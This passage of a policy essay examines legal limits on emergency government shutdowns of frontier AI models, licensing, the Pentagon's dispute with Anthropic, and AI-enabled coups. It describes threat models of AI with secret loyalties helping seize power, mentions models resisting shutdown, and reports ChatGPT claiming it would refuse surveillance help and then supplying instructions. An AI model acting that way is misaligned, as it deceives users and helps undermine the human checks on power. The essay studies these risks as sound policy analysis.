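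The government could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable 5's answers. But people can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, and the export rules still treat source code and finished programs differently. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might be controlled information. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, called the letter's legal ground "very shaky".

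No court settled the question. A customer sued on 23 June, saying losing the models threatened its existence (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)), but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*).

Export control also did not fit the danger well. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak, while a Canadian engineer on a work visa could not have used the model to help fix it.

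The threat of another order remained after this one was lifted. An executive order from earlier in June set up a voluntary scheme in which companies can show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. It says that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. But Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the scheme. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest. A company that gives in to such a request has no formal decision to appeal against.

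### How courts handle emergencies

Suppose a developer plans to knock down a historic building tomorrow morning. A neighbour who believes this is illegal can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, and in a true emergency the judge can grant it without hearing from the developer. The order must state its reasons and exactly what it forbids, and it lasts no more than 14 days unless the judge extends it (Florida Justice's *FRCP 65 Injunctions*).

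The neighbour then has to justify a longer order. The court must hold a hearing as soon as it can, ahead of almost all its other business, and must dissolve the order if the neighbour doesn't argue for it at the hearing. The developer can ask to end it sooner on two days' notice. These rules are in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*. A restraining order issued on 12 June would have expired on 26 June unless a judge had extended it.

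Congress has put similar limits on the Environmental Protection Agency. Under the Clean Air Act, the agency can order a polluter to stop when there is no time to go to court. It must first consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information. According to the text on GovInfo, the order lasts no more than 60 days unless the agency sues within that time. If it sues, the order lasts another 14 days, or longer if the judge allows it.

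The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, has weaker limits. It would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down a model after certain incidents. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as refused.

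| | Lutnick's order | Court restraining order | Clean Air Act order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | None explained in the letter | Immediate harm that nobody could undo | Imminent and substantial danger to health or the environment | A listed incident has already happened |
| Duration | Until further notice | 14 days, unless extended | 60 days, unless the agency sues | No limit |
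| Who must act to keep it in force | Nobody | The person who asked for it | The agency | Nobody |
| Who reviews it | A court, if somebody sues | The judge, at a prompt hearing | A judge, once the agency sues | The secretary, then an appeals court if the company asks |

Lieu's bill would not have applied in June. It covers incidents such as a model resisting shutdown, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least ten people, but not a jailbreak that researchers find in a test, however dangerous. This makes the bill too narrow about when the government may act, and it is also too generous about what happens afterwards.

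A short expiry doesn't suit every danger, though. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, three days after its second fatal crash and before anyone had established the cause. It set no date for the aircraft's return, and it lifted the ban in November 2020 only after specifying the corrections that every plane needed. If the ban had expired after 14 days, a missed deadline could have put the planes back in the air before they were fixed. But the two crashes were strong evidence of danger, and the government didn't have evidence that strong in June 2026. The burden of proof could therefore start with the government, which would have to convince a judge that a model was seriously dangerous, and then shift to the company, which would have to show that it had fixed the problem.

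Officials can also get around a judge's ruling. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the ban because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The department withdrew the ban and issued a new one with the same effect. The judge found the department in contempt of court, but an appeals court reversed that finding because his ruling had covered only the first ban.

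Governments could abuse the power to stop AI, but incident reports suggest that inaction is much more common than overreaction. Perez examined 1,213 reported incidents of harm or near harm from AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80% of them. The figure is approximate because two language models classified the incidents, and they agreed about four times in five on what had stopped the system.

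### Constitutional limits on licensing

Congress could require companies to get a licence before releasing powerful models, instead of waiting for emergencies. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that American courts would probably uphold such a requirement, but only if a new law established it. Courts are reluctant to let an agency make decisions of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly authorised it to.

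The most serious constitutional objection is that licensing restricts speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people produce with it, but not its weights. Even if a court disagreed about the weights, it might still allow licensing that included enough procedural protections. A law requiring AI research to be kept secret would be much harder to defend, because courts presume that a ban on publishing is unconstitutional.

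The Supreme Court described the necessary protection in a 1965 case about film censorship in Maryland. It required censors to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and to prove that the law allowed them to ban it. The court then had to rule promptly. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, challenged the requirement that he get an export licence before publishing an encryption program. A district judge ruled for him. An appeals panel did too, partly because the licensing system lacked these protections. The appeals court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case, so the opinion doesn't bind other courts, but licensing AI through export law could still be challenged on the same grounds.

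Mark and Scher also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. A licensing law would therefore need an emergency power for dangers that appear after a model is licensed.

### Elements of a fair emergency order

A law that borrowed from these precedents could set the following conditions:

1. *Authority.* Congress gives one named official the power to restrict an AI model, so that nobody has to stretch a law about exports.
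2. *Evidence.* The official signs a statement of the facts that show a serious and imminent danger. Government testers check whether other available models can do the same thing, before the order if possible and otherwise within three days.
3. *Warning.* The company sees the evidence and gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless an attack is already under way. If some evidence is secret, a representative with a security clearance sees it.
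4. *Narrowness.* The order restricts no more than the danger requires. Blocking one technique or one kind of request comes before shutting down a whole model, and hospitals or power companies that depend on the model get time to switch.
5. *Expiry.* The order ends after 14 days unless a judge extends it at a hearing where the government has to prove the danger. An independent technical expert advises the judge.
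6. *Return.* An extended order states what the company must do to get the model back, and who will test the repair.
7. *Publication.* The government publishes the order and its reasons, leaving out only details that would help attackers.
8. *Equal treatment.* The same standard applies to every company, and the government can't issue the order again without new evidence.

Some members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick about most of these points on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) contains 12 questions, including whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and what would lead the department to lift the order.

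Under these conditions, the government could still have acted on 12 June, but its testers would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models by 15 June. If they had found what Anthropic says it found, the order would have been hard to defend at a hearing. If the jailbreak had instead helped people make biological weapons, the government would probably have won, and the model would have stayed offline until an independent tester had checked the fix. But judges tend to defer to officials on national security, so the hearing might protect a company less than it seems to. An order would also do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

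### The Pentagon and its supplier

The June order followed months of conflict between the administration and Anthropic over the government's own use of AI. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Claude for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted two exceptions, for controlling autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. When they failed to agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and designated the company a supply-chain risk. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Herrera and Nolan note that no American business had received this label before.

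Courts have since reached different conclusions about two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

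The government has a good democratic argument against letting AI companies veto uses they dislike. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Aircraft manufacturers don't choose military targets, and a general planning an operation can't have a supplier deciding halfway through that it disapproves. A firm with different politics might also use a veto to refuse to help defend an ally.

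Anthropic's position also has merit, because "lawful" is a weak limit when the law is out of date. American agencies can buy records of people's movements from data brokers without a warrant. Searching those records for everyone who attended a protest used to take many analysts, and AI can make it easy before Congress has decided whether to allow it. A company is also entitled to say that its product isn't reliable enough for a particular job, just as aircraft manufacturers tell air forces how fast a plane can safely fly.

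Whichever side is right, refusing to buy from a company is different from penalising it. The Pentagon may reasonably want a supplier that accepts its terms. Telling other firms not to use a supplier's AI on Pentagon work is harsher and needs evidence of a risk specific to that supplier. Anthropic's ability to influence what its model does is not such a risk, because any competitor that hosts and updates a model can do the same.

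A contractual veto may not achieve much anyway, because a company can't enforce limits on uses it can't see. After an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026). Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, argues that safeguards have to cover risky uses hidden from the public as well as public releases. Congress could limit autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance by law for every supplier, and give a security-cleared inspector access to the logs. That would answer the Pentagon's objection to private vetoes without relying on its promise to restrain itself.

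### Replacing the people who might refuse

Abusing state power has always taken many people to read letters, draw up lists, make arrests and guard prisoners. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff, and even more informers, to watch 16 million people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that needing other people has limited what leaders can do, and that AI could remove this limit by doing those people's work.

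They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are loyal to the leader personally. Somebody who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which would be hard to detect. Or a small group, perhaps inside a government or an AI company, could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

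Two historical cases suggest that refusing a government's demands can limit its power. In 1670 an English jury refused to convict the Quaker William Penn for preaching in the street, even after the judge locked the jurors up without food. One juror, Edward Bushell, challenged his later imprisonment, and his case established that judges can't punish jurors for their verdict. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power, but officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed.

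But human conscience is an unreliable safeguard, and it has sometimes failed terribly. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Józefów, Poland, told his men to shoot the town's Jews and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel able to do it. Only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted the offer at first, and the battalion murdered about 1,500 people that day.

Even so, a plot that needs many people is fragile. If it needs 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, it is about 90%. The real difference is smaller because people influence one another, as they did at Józefów. But 1,000 copies of the same AI model are even less independent. If one copy accepts an order, the rest probably will too, so getting all 1,000 to cooperate is little harder than getting one to.

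AI can't yet replace most soldiers or prison guards, but it is already useful for the desk work of surveillance. In February 2025, OpenAI closed accounts that it linked to China, whose users had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding discussions of human rights protests on social media.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One answer is to build AI that refuses illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should serve the people they work for only within the law. Like a conscientious official, an agent would refuse to break core parts of constitutional and criminal law, whoever gave the order. Copying such an agent 1,000 times would be an advantage, because all the copies would refuse.

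Current models are some way from this. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports 55 plain requests for help with surveillance tasks, such as planning a network of hidden microphones in a flat. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them (60%). It sometimes said it would refuse and then supplied the instructions anyway. Hussain chose the requests to show what the model could produce, and some could have had innocent purposes, so 60% is not a general rate. Much government surveillance is also legal, and a law-following AI would help with it.

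The harder problem is who decides what the law means. If the AI company decides, its lawyers have a less visible form of the veto that the Pentagon objected to. If the government decides, the AI may refuse very little. In 2002, Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that waterboarding prisoners would not break the law against torture. An AI that accepted official legal advice would have helped the CIA do it until the department withdrew the main opinion behind that advice two years later.

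Courts are the obvious institutions to interpret the law, but they usually rule after the event, and sometimes not at all. An AI that had to enforce Lutnick's order would have needed to know whether using Fable 5 from abroad was an export. Legal scholars disagreed about this, and the only lawsuit ended without a ruling.

Military law offers a partial solution. American soldiers must generally obey orders, but they have no excuse for obeying one that a person of ordinary sense would know to be unlawful, such as an order to kill prisoners. A government AI could follow a similar rule. It would refuse to commit any of the clear violations on a published list, such as falsifying votes, arresting judges for their rulings or searching a home without the required warrant. If an order's legality was doubtful, the AI would ask for a named official to take responsibility in writing and send a copy to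 an independent lawyer. If the action could not be undone, the AI would wait for an answer before acting.

This rule would still need protection from the people it restrains. A government that has a model's weights can train the refusals out of it, so outside inspectors would have to test whether the version in use still refuses and whether it has secret loyalties. An official could also lie to the AI, for example by claiming that a judge had approved a search. If courts signed their warrants electronically, the AI could easily catch this lie by checking the signature.

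Requiring an AI to follow the law doesn't help once the law itself becomes unjust. In March 1933 the German parliament passed an act that let Hitler's government make laws on its own. Much of what the government then did was legal under those laws, and an AI that obeyed every new statute would have carried it out. Telling the AI to put the constitution first would help only while somebody independent could still decide what the constitution meant.

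For this reason, legislatures should decide which government jobs AI may not take over completely. They could require a human officer to approve every arrest and a human jury to decide every serious criminal trial, however good the software becomes. Human officers and jurors are slower and more expensive than software, and most will usually do what the government asks, but a government that needs thousands of them can't be sure that they all will. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single company's hidden instructions could control all of it.
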